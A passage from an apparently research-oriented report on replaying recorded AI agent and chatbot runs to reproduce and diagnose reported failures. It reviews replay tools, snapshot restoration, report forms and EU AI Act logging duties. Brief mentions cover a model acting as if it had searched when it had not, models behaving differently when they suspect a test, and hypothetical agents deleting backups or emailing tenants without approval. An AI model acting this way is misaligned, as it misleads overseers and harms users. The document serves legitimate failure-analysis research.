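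Chawla and Koul recorded six failures, including a refund that used an order number as the amount, an email to far too many people, and the deletion of a production file. Across 20 repetitions, every replay was identical to the recording. However, the six agents used simulated models that always gave the same answer, so the test shows that the replay mechanism works, but not that it works on recordings from a real model.

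If the record is complete and unaltered, a full replay can establish what happened. The replay never calls the model, so it can't estimate p, the chance that the model fails again from the original state.

Chronicle is more useful when part of the run is live and the rest is replayed. In the recording of a failed trade, a customer asks for a trade worth about $1,000, but the model passes 1,000 to a tool that treats it as a number of shares and sells about $190,000 worth. To test a fix, a developer replays the model's recorded instruction and runs the new version of the tool. The test passes if the new tool blocks the sale. The developer can run this test after every code change, without paying for a model call, to check that the failure hasn't returned.

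For all six failures, these tests failed the faulty code and passed both the fix and harmless edits. Replaying every response failed all three versions, because the new tool never ran. Chawla and Koul also made 192 small changes to the fixed tools, such as reversing a comparison. The tests caught 51 of them, including every change that would have let the recorded unsafe action through. Most of the others had no effect on the recorded input, but a different trade could still expose them, since each test covers only one trade. The researchers also wrote the failures, fixes and tests together, so the results are weak evidence of how many faults the method would catch in other software.

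This kind of test suits failures that a company can fix in the software around the model. In the epilepsy conversation, the bad advice came from the model itself, so replaying its recorded answer would not show whether an updated model still gives that advice.

A recording also has no response to replay if a changed agent makes a request that wasn't in the original run, such as for a different web page. Chronicle raises an error if the agent makes a recorded type of call more or fewer times than before, but it doesn't detect when the same calls happen in a different order. If a developer forgets to mark a call for recording, that call runs live, and a tool that reads a clock or a database may depend on something the record doesn't contain.

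The names of replay features can mislead reviewers. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes another recorder for agents, which has five replay modes. Its "exact" mode only reports whether the record includes a fixed software environment and a seed for every call, without running anything. The documentation doesn't guarantee identical replies from hosted models, and it describes re-running a prompt a month later as a new experiment.

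Gonuguntla's main experiment shows why recordings are poor evidence about an updated model. She switched coding agents to a different model partway through a task and let them continue. When the switch came early, about three-quarters of the agents took a different action at the first step. She then tried to predict the outcomes from recordings in which each model had worked alone. Her predictions missed all three successes that the switches produced and included two that didn't happen. Five cases are very few, but they illustrate why a company has to run its new model to learn whether it repeats an old failure.

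### Re-running the recorded steps and then continuing live

A second method replays the first part of a run from the recording and runs the rest live. SymTrace, a system by Luan and colleagues, restarts a group of cooperating agents from the original task and intercepts each call to a model or tool. If the call matches the recorded one in content and position, SymTrace returns the recorded result. Otherwise, the replay stops. Once the agents reach the step under investigation, the models and tools run live.

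Luan and colleagues say that four conditions have to hold for the beginning to be reliable:

1. The task, starting state, code and settings are the same.
2. The agents' software always behaves the same way when it receives the same inputs in the same state.
3. The record includes every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the run.
4. The system returns a recorded result only after checking that it belongs to the current call.

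A recorded result restores only what the agent saw. Suppose an agent created a customer account and then used it. In the replay, SymTrace returns the recorded message that the account exists, but doesn't create the account. When the live part begins, the agent tries to log in and fails. The reviewer would need to reset the service and safely create the account again, or restore a saved copy.

The researchers tested SymTrace on 536 failures on web tasks, and every recorded step it reused matched the original. Replaying those steps raised the average recurrence rate from 68% to 81% and the share of failures that recurred in all three attempts from 41% to 52%. The remaining variation came from the steps that ran live. In one case, three replays with identical beginnings produced three different unsupported answers.

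For agents like these, restarting from the task is close to final-prompt replay, because the task is the only message a person sent. Compared with restarting, restoring the history raised the chance of reproducing a failure by 13 percentage points on average. The effect was much larger in many of the experiments that researchers designed to make history matter. But most of the replays here restored very little history. The gain was 9.8 points when SymTrace reused two or three steps, 17.8 with four to eight, and 25.7 with nine or more. The three groups contain different failures, so the extra steps may not be the only reason for the larger gains.

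The same study shows why a reviewer should check how an agent failed as well as whether it failed. When Luan and colleagues restarted failed tasks up to three times, only 6.9% ever succeeded. So most restarts that didn't reproduce the original failure probably failed in some other way. A reviewer who recorded only pass or fail would mistakenly count them as reproductions.

A pass can also mislead. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, and the original agents couldn't find the data. A restarted run answered 30%, which the automatic checker accepted, but the agents admitted they were relying on general weather patterns, so the cause of the original failure remained. Success was also unstable. When the researchers re-ran 54 successful tasks three times each, the agents failed in 85 of the 162 attempts.

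### Executing the recorded commands again

SymTrace supplies recorded tool results. For a coding agent, a researcher can instead rerun the recorded commands to rebuild the files. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this with runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. They started each run in a fresh container and executed its commands in order. After every step, they compared the printed output, the changed files and other details with the record. They ignored differences in values such as timestamps and temporary file names, and discarded a run at the first mismatch of any other kind.

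Of 94 runs, 70 (74%) replayed exactly to the end. In the other 24, the median first mismatch came at step 17, and a quarter had one by about step nine. Nearly all the mismatches were in text that commands printed, such as random tokens or lists whose order changes from run to run, rather than in files.

Gonuguntla used the same benchmark and rebuilt 707 of 708 environments. Her check was looser, which probably explains much of the difference. She compared return codes, which mostly show whether a command succeeded, rather than everything the command printed.

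Shen and colleagues dropped the runs they couldn't replay and replaced some of them with others of the same kind. A reviewer can't drop or replace a user's report like that. If one report in four fails a strict check, the reviewer has to decide whether each mismatch matters or judge the report some other way.

Once the researchers had rebuilt a run, they saved its container at regular intervals and let the agent continue live from each saved point at least eight times to estimate its chance of success there. In one failed run on the plotting library Matplotlib, the agent ran a search at step 6 and turned to the wrong part of the code. Nine of 32 continuations started before that step succeeded, compared with none of the 32 started after it. The search itself did no damage, and someone reading the transcript could easily overlook it.

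This is much stronger evidence than a single replay, because it gives the failure rate before and after each stage. It also takes far more computation. Shen and colleagues ran an average of 331 continuations for each of the 47 failures they analysed with their main model. A reviewer who only wants to confirm a failure needs far fewer continuations, all starting from the same point.

### What counts as a match

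Strict checks on printed text can reject good replays. Liu and Lu show this with 71 old failures from the AppWorld environment, whose recorded code they ran again. The table shows how many replays matched the record under the original settings, as far as the researchers could reconstruct them, and how many matched with the random-number generator reset before every step.

| What had to match | Reconstructed settings | Random numbers reset each step |
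| --- | --- | --- |
| Printed text, database changes and test results | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and test results | 66 | 70 |
| Test results only | 70 | 70 |

One replay didn't finish within the time limit, so no column reaches 71. The gap of 26 replays in the top row falls to four when printed text doesn't count. Most of the rejected replays differed only because AppWorld issued login tokens with different expiry times. Runs with at most one login always passed the strict check, while only one of the 30 runs with two or more logins passed under the reconstructed settings.

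It is also risky to count a replay as good because its database and score match, since a live agent, unlike recorded code, might respond differently to different text. In four cases, the printed text and test results matched but the contents of the phone app's database did not.

Liu and Lu also found hidden differences between two replays that had passed every check in the table. Both replays came from the same original run and had identical databases. When the researchers requested a password reset in each, the app gave the same response but stored different reset codes, because the two random-number generators had reached different positions. Starting the generators from the same point removed the difference. Both codes were presumably valid, so this difference was harmless.

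The difference in login tokens was more important. Over 20 logins, one replay had received 20 different tokens, while the other had received the same token every time. The researchers ran a short program that logged out of the current session and then tried the first token. In the replay with 20 different tokens, the first one still worked, and the program could add a playlist. In the other replay, logging out had cancelled the only token, so the app rejected the request. The researchers wrote the program to expose this difference, and they don't know how often a real agent would run into it. But the test shows that two replays with the same text, database and score can still allow different actions next.

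### Restoring a saved environment

The third method saves a copy of the environment during the run and restores it later, which avoids repeating the earlier commands. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether restored copies continue the same way as the original. They used AgentCE-Bench, a set of simulated tasks for agents, and wrote their own software for saving and restoring its state.

The researchers replaced the model with a fixed program, so any difference had to come from the environment. The program always chose the correct next action and retried a tool if it failed. The benchmark can make tools fail at random, and the researchers set the failure rate to 5% and then to 20%. They saved 24 states and compared the continuation from each with the live run.

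To check a restored copy, the researchers computed a hash, a short code that changes if any of the saved data changes. The hashes were identical for every copy. With random tool failures switched off, the copies passed all the checks. The hash also detected all 45 small changes they deliberately made to the saved data.

Many of the restored copies continued differently from the live run when tool failures were switched on. The table shows how many of the 24 states diverged.

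| How the researchers obtained the continuation | 5% tool failures | 20% tool failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ran the task again from the start with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Rebuilt the state by repeating the recorded steps | 0 | 0 |
| Restored the saved copy | 9 | 20 |
| Restored the saved copy and the position in the random stream | 0 | 0 |

A seeded random-number generator works like a long, fixed list of numbers. If someone saves the environment after the live run has used the first 40 numbers, the live run continues with number 41, but a restored copy starts a new process with the same seed and begins again at number 1. The copy's tools still fail 5% or 20% of the time, but at different moments than in the live run. The saved data didn't include the position in the list, so the hash couldn't detect that it was lost. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp recorded the position and restored it, every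 copy matched the live run.

Repeating the recorded steps also worked, because it used up the same 40 numbers. Saving the running process's entire memory would normally preserve the position too. The fault was in what this software saved, so the figures of 9 and 20 don't predict how often other systems will diverge.

Two reasonable checks missed the problem. When the researchers restored five copies of each state and compared them with one another, all five agreed in all 24 states because they had all restarted at number 1. The copies have to match a separate continuation of the original run, either the live one or one rebuilt from the recorded steps. Checking the final scores didn't reveal the problem either, because the program kept retrying until each tool worked, so the scores were the same in every comparison.

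If a backup tool failed once, a real agent might retry, continue without a backup or try a riskier method. Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't include a model in their experiment, so they couldn't measure whether the different tool failures would have changed an agent's behaviour. They showed that the environments diverged, but not that any agent failure would have disappeared.

They found another hidden problem in AppWorld. When they restored a copy of the database files, the software kept using an older version still open in memory and gave no error. Their check of the restored state caught this. After they cleared the old version, all 25 test replays matched.

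### Testing whether the history caused the failure

A faithful replay shows that a failure can happen again from the same state, but not which part of the state caused it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore call for continuing the run with only the suspected part of the history changed. Before that, they want researchers to measure how well the restored state matches the original.

They describe four changes a researcher can make: correcting earlier mistakes, attributing the same words to a different speaker, replacing the history with neutral text of the same length, or inserting a mistake that wasn't there. The earlier experiments with invented game records and relabelled claims each made a change of this kind.

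Shen and colleagues provide good evidence that reading the transcript is a poor substitute for replaying the run. They asked four AI judges to mark the first mistake in each of 47 failed runs. At about two-thirds of the steps the judges marked, the agent's measured chance of success didn't fall at all. Only 7 of the judges' 188 answers named the step where it fell most. That comparison is a little harsh on the judges, because the first mistake needn't be the most damaging one. In 30 of the runs, no single step accounted for at least half of the loss. Still, a company that relied on such a judge to find the cause would often investigate the wrong step.

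Changing the history can create an unnatural situation. If an agent deleted a file and a researcher removes the deletion from its history, the agent will find the file missing without knowing why. Because the file is still gone, this test measures only the effect of what the agent read. To measure the full effect of the deletion, the researcher has to either return to a point before it or restore the file as well as changing the history.

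Few studies meet the standard so far. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two AI coders classify 41 papers on why agents fail, working from summaries. Each coder found at most three papers that restored a working state partway through a run and continued the same agent. The researchers found no report of how closely restored runs matched the originals for any of the earlier methods they examined. They have designed an experiment that would meet their standard but haven't run it.

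### Exact and statistical agreement

Whether a restored run must match the original exactly or only statistically depends on the claim being tested. To show that an agent deleted the backups in a particular run because of a certain message, a reviewer first needs the restored run to repeat the original step for step, given the same random numbers and an unchanged history. The reviewer can then change the message and attribute any difference to it. The claim that the message makes agents more likely to delete backups is about rates, so the restored state only has to produce each outcome about as often as the original.

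Pakhomov and Nijkamp's restored copies failed the exact test but might well have passed a statistical one, since the copies' tools failed at the same rate as in the live run. Exact agreement may be impossible with hosted models, so a reviewer will usually have to use a statistical test.

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a user asks an agent to free some disk space. A tool returns the message "old backups are safe to remove", and the agent later deletes a folder of backups. The company has the full record of the run and a saved copy of the environment from just before the agent chose what to delete. A reviewer suspects that the message led to the deletion. The reviewer decides in advance to treat two deletion rates as matching if the 95% interval for their difference stays within ten percentage points of zero, then runs 300 continuations under each of three conditions.

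| Starting state | History | Backups deleted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps | Unchanged | 162 of 300 (54%) |
| Restored from the saved copy | Unchanged | 165 of 300 (55%) |
| Restored from the saved copy | Message replaced with a neutral one of equal length | 24 of 300 (8%) |

The top two rows test the restoration. The rates differ by one point, with a 95% interval from about 7 points lower to 9 points higher, so the saved copy passes. If the rates had been 54% and 20%, the reviewer would have had to find out what was missing before going further. Agreement on this one outcome doesn't prove the two states are identical, and both could lack something the original run had.

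The bottom two rows show that replacing the message lowers the deletion rate by 47 percentage points, with an interval from about 41 to 53. The message therefore accounts for most of the risk, though the agent still deletes the backups in 8% of runs without it. Fixing the tool that sent the message would help, but the company would also need to find out why the agent sometimes deletes backups anyway.

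With 40 continuations per condition instead of 300, the reviewer might see 22 deletions with the message and 3 without it. The interval for that difference runs from about 30 to 65 points, which is still clear evidence that the message matters. But if the rebuilt state also produced 22 deletions in 40, the interval for the difference between the two unchanged conditions would extend about 22 points on either side of zero. So 40 continuations can be enough to detect a large effect but too few to confirm that the restored state behaves like the original.

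A reviewer who only needs to decide whether to accept the user's report can skip most of this. If the deletion occurs in 55% of continuations, running five with the unchanged history gives a 98% chance of reproducing it at least once.

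## Proposed rules for verifying multi-step failures

A reviewer can run these replays only if someone saved the original state and the reviewer can find it from the report. Researchers have proposed better report forms and fuller records, and OpenAI already tests new models before release by having them continue real conversations.

### What a report should contain

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard report for AI flaws, based on the ones that software security researchers use. The report is meant to help developers "validate, triage, and reproduce" flaws. Its questions would depend on the case, for example on whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could exploit it deliberately. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), Longpre and colleagues also want companies to protect good-faith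 testers from lawsuits and account bans. This would especially help with multi-step failures, because a tester may need to send dozens of suspicious-looking messages to show one, and a ban could block access to the conversation that contains the evidence.

Some of the same researchers then built an online form, FLARE-AI, and released it as a demo in mid-2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explain in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a reporter has to complete six fields and can complete up to thirty. At launch, the demo delivered reports to only a few organisations. The optional fields that Longpre and colleagues list include session identifiers, steps to reproduce the flaw, and statistical measures. None of them is specifically for stored memory or an agent's files, although a reporter can upload files as evidence.

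The statistical measures could help a reviewer decide how many replays to run. For example, if the reporter saw the model fail in 3 of 20 tries, the reviewer would need about 19 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

For stateful failures, the most valuable field is probably the session identifier, a code that points to one conversation or agent run in the company's records. The company can use it to look up the whole context, including the hidden parts, so the woman with epilepsy wouldn't have to copy out forty turns. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that OpenAI's feedback process already accepts a conversation ID for this purpose.

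Reporters also shouldn't have to explain why the model failed. FLARE-AI has a section on the factors responsible for a failure, but academics whom Longpre and colleagues consulted doubted that an outsider could know whether training data or a system prompt was the cause. The academics suggested making such fields optional and asking only for the reporter's best assessment.

### What the company has to keep

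An identifier is useless once the company has deleted the record. Ezell and colleagues therefore propose that the company should keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of the software around it, and share them if investigators ask. The incident report itself would give the exact model and system version, settings such as the temperature and random seed, basic details of the agent's tools, and a redacted log.

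Under the proposed rules, companies would also record the state of each tool before, during and after the agent uses it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. The agent's log may not include this. If an agent works through a web browser, its log may consist of screenshots, which wouldn't show that the user had agreed to a site's data policy in an earlier session. Some details, such as which software libraries are installed, exist only on the user's computer, so the company would have to ask the user for them.

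Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period if an investigation begins. Companies could keep logs for longer when agents do riskier work, such as making purchases. In 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. If no filter flags a failure and the user reports it on day 40, the log may already have been deleted. Some customers have agreements under which the company normally stores nothing, and Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in those cases.

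### Continuing real conversations with a new model

OpenAI's method shows that a company can replay stored context on a large scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a message from the user. A new model then writes the next reply, and an automated grader checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They aim to predict how often the new model will fail after release, but a reviewer could use the technique to check a single report.

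Forecasts based on real conversations correctly predicted whether a kind of prohibited content would become more or less common 92% of the time, counting only kinds whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which had caused earlier models to misbehave, predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time. However, the conversation-based forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming that each failure would stay as common as it had been.

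The replayed conversations also looked realistic to GPT-5.2. When the researchers asked it to distinguish tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones. This matters because a model that suspects a test may behave differently, as AISI found.

For a reviewer, the most useful part of the study is its check on the replay itself. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own past conversations. If the replay set-up matched the product, failures should have been about as common as in real use, but some kinds were not. The largest gap was in how often GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences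 between the replay set-up and the product. They suspect the main cause was the different software they used to generate replies, which they have since corrected.

A similar mismatch could make a reviewer reject a genuine report even after restoring the whole conversation. If the mismatch reduced the chance of a failure from 50% to 2.4%, also a factor of 21, all ten replays would miss the failure 79% of the time. A company should test its replay software on known failures before relying on replays that find no failure.

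Agents are harder to replay because their tools may be able to change live systems. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff and had another model imitate the tools. They gave the simulating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. A judge shown a real and a simulated continuation side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The rate was 11.6% when the simulating model had none of this help. Simulation is still weaker evidence than a restored environment, because two runs can look the same and allow different actions next, as the login tokens in AppWorld showed. But it is much safer if the original failure harmed someone.

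### A graded procedure

The following procedure combines these proposals with the research on replay. Nobody appears to have published or tested it as a whole.

1. Check the logs to see whether the reported event happened.
2. Replay the full context several times.
3. If the failure doesn't appear, restore the files, memory and tools as well.
4. Once it appears, remove or change parts of the history to find the cause.

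Suppose a property manager uses an agent to handle email for a block of sixty flats. On Monday, she tells it not to send tenants anything without her approval. On Thursday, in the same conversation, she writes, "Can you do the boiler notice?" The agent emails last year's notice, with the wrong date, to all sixty tenants. She reports the failure through a form that attaches the session identifier. The table uses invented results to show what a reviewer might find. The replays use a simulated email tool, so they don't reach the tenants.

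| Step | Result | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check the logs | The agent sent sixty emails without approval | Occurred but not yet reproduced |
| Replay from Thursday's message with the full context but an empty folder | The agent waits for approval in all 20 replays | Occurred but not yet reproduced |
| Restore the folder and saved notes | The agent sends the old notice in 11 of 20 replays | Reproduced, depends on state |
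| Remove a saved note about an earlier approval | The agent sends it in 10 of 20 | No clear effect from the note |
| Restore the note and rename the file "Boiler notice APPROVED" | The agent sends it in 1 of 20 | Main cause found |

The agent had treated the word "APPROVED" in the name of last year's file as permission to send it.

### Checking the logs

The log shows that the event happened, so the company can warn the tenants and limit mass emails before anyone reproduces the failure. A reviewer who only replayed the conversation would have seen twenty clean results and might have closed the report.

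The log also makes a strict confirmation rule much less necessary, because such a rule mainly screens out false reports. Once the company knows the event occurred, a single reproduction is enough reason to look for a cause.

A reporter could submit an edited or invented history, and a reviewer can't easily detect this from a pasted transcript. The company can avoid the problem by replaying its own record instead of the reporter's copy. If it has no record, it can still replay the transcript. A failure would then show a weakness in the model but wouldn't prove that the reported incident happened, and the reviewer should state this in the verdict. But if there is no record and the replays don't reproduce the failure, the reviewer can't distinguish a forged report from a genuine one that lacks some of its state, and none of these proposals solves that problem.

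Transcripts can also contain private information, such as a user's illness or the tenants' addresses. FLARE-AI scans free text for personal details and restricts who can see the full report. The reporter can avoid sending the transcript to anyone new by providing an identifier instead, since the company already holds the transcript. Redaction is safer for privacy, but it can remove the cause of the failure. For example, the chatbot may behave differently if someone deletes the name of the epilepsy medicine. A reviewer inside the company could replay both versions and compare the failure rates before sharing the redacted one. Protecting the privacy of people such as the tenants, who never agreed to the company's terms, is harder.

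An identifier also helps reporters who lack access to the system's details, but it may not be enough if one company built the product on another's model. The product's maker may have the files and tool results while the model's developer has records of the requests, so the two companies would have to combine their records. Outside researchers usually can't see either set. Ezell and colleagues propose secure access for investigators after severe incidents, but an ordinary user who disagrees with a verdict would still have no way to check it.

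### Replaying the context and restoring the rest

The twenty clean replays show, with 95% confidence, that the failure's chance was below about 14% in that set-up, but they don't rule out that the conversation alone could produce it. A reviewer should report the number of replays and what they restored, since "not reproduced" could otherwise mean one attempt with only the last message or a hundred with everything restored.

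If the failure never reappears, the verdict should remain "occurred but not yet reproduced". The company can save the state and replay it when a similar report arrives or when it improves its replay software. If the company closes the report, it would discard evidence it may not be able to collect again.

Cost is a weak objection to replaying chatbot failures. Replaying 1,000 reports ten times each would take 10,000 replies, while Williams and colleagues generated 300,000 for one of their tests, which used public conversations. Agent failures take more work to replay, but the graded procedure limits the cost by restoring the environment only when a simpler replay doesn't reproduce the failure. A company could also start with the most serious reports. None of these proposals includes an estimate of the cost per report of restoring an agent's full state, so it is unclear how many reports a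 company could afford to replay that way.

### Removing parts of the history

The reviewer should first check how closely the restored state matches the original, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend. The reviewer can then change one item at a time.

In the boiler example, renaming the file reduced failures from 11 in 20 to 1 in 20. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 22 to 70 percentage points, so the file name clearly matters, though the size of its effect is uncertain. Removing the saved note changed the number of failures by only one in 20, but that result is compatible with a reduction of up to about 33 points, so the note may have contributed too. The company should fix how the agent recognises approval rather than just delete the old file, because other customers will have files with similar names.

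Restoring everything could also lead a company to accept contrived cases. Someone might build a 200-turn conversation that no ordinary user would have and claim a reward when the model fails. The failure would be real, but the company could give it a low priority. Publishing results for each type of multi-turn attack, as Cisco proposes, would show which models are vulnerable, but not whether a particular history is realistic.

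A company could search its past conversations for similar cases to estimate how common the failure is, but the search can easily miss a rare one. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a random sample of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing it. Attackers also construct unusual conversation histories, so a failure can be rare in ordinary use and still dangerous. How much a company should spend on fixing a rare but serious failure is partly a value judgement, which more replays can't settle.

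### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to build in automatic event logs. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

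Article 73's separate duty to report serious incidents has applied since 2 August 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, defines these incidents to include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. However, the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk have been postponed, so it is unclear how much effect the reporting duty will have before December 2027.

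According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider normally has at most 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later, so it doesn't have to reproduce the failure before reporting it. It must then investigate, but until it has told the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This rule protects some evidence, but it doesn't clearly prevent a routine model update or scheduled log deletion.

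The EU didn't delay its rules for general-purpose models, including the reporting duties for the largest ones, according to the National Law Review. A 2025 draft of the code of practice for these models, quoted by Ezell and colleagues, calls for companies to describe the chain of events behind a serious incident "as far as it is reconstructable", so a company that kept few records could report little about what happened.

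The July amendments also allow the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to order a company to keep the data and documents needed to assess whether it is following the law. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Office alone supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A retention order could preserve an agent's files and memory, but only if they still exist. The 15-day limit starts when the provider learns of the incident, which may be after it has deleted the records.

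These duties would probably not preserve enough state for a full replay. The logs have to record events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system, but the Act doesn't specifically require them to include everything the model read, its stored memory or a copy of its files. In the boiler example, a log could record that the agent sent sixty emails but not the name of the file that prompted it to send them. That agent probably isn't a high-risk system anyway, and neither is a general chatbot that gives bad advice about epilepsy medicine. To replay such failures, a company would have to keep more than the Act requires and still comply with EU data protection law.
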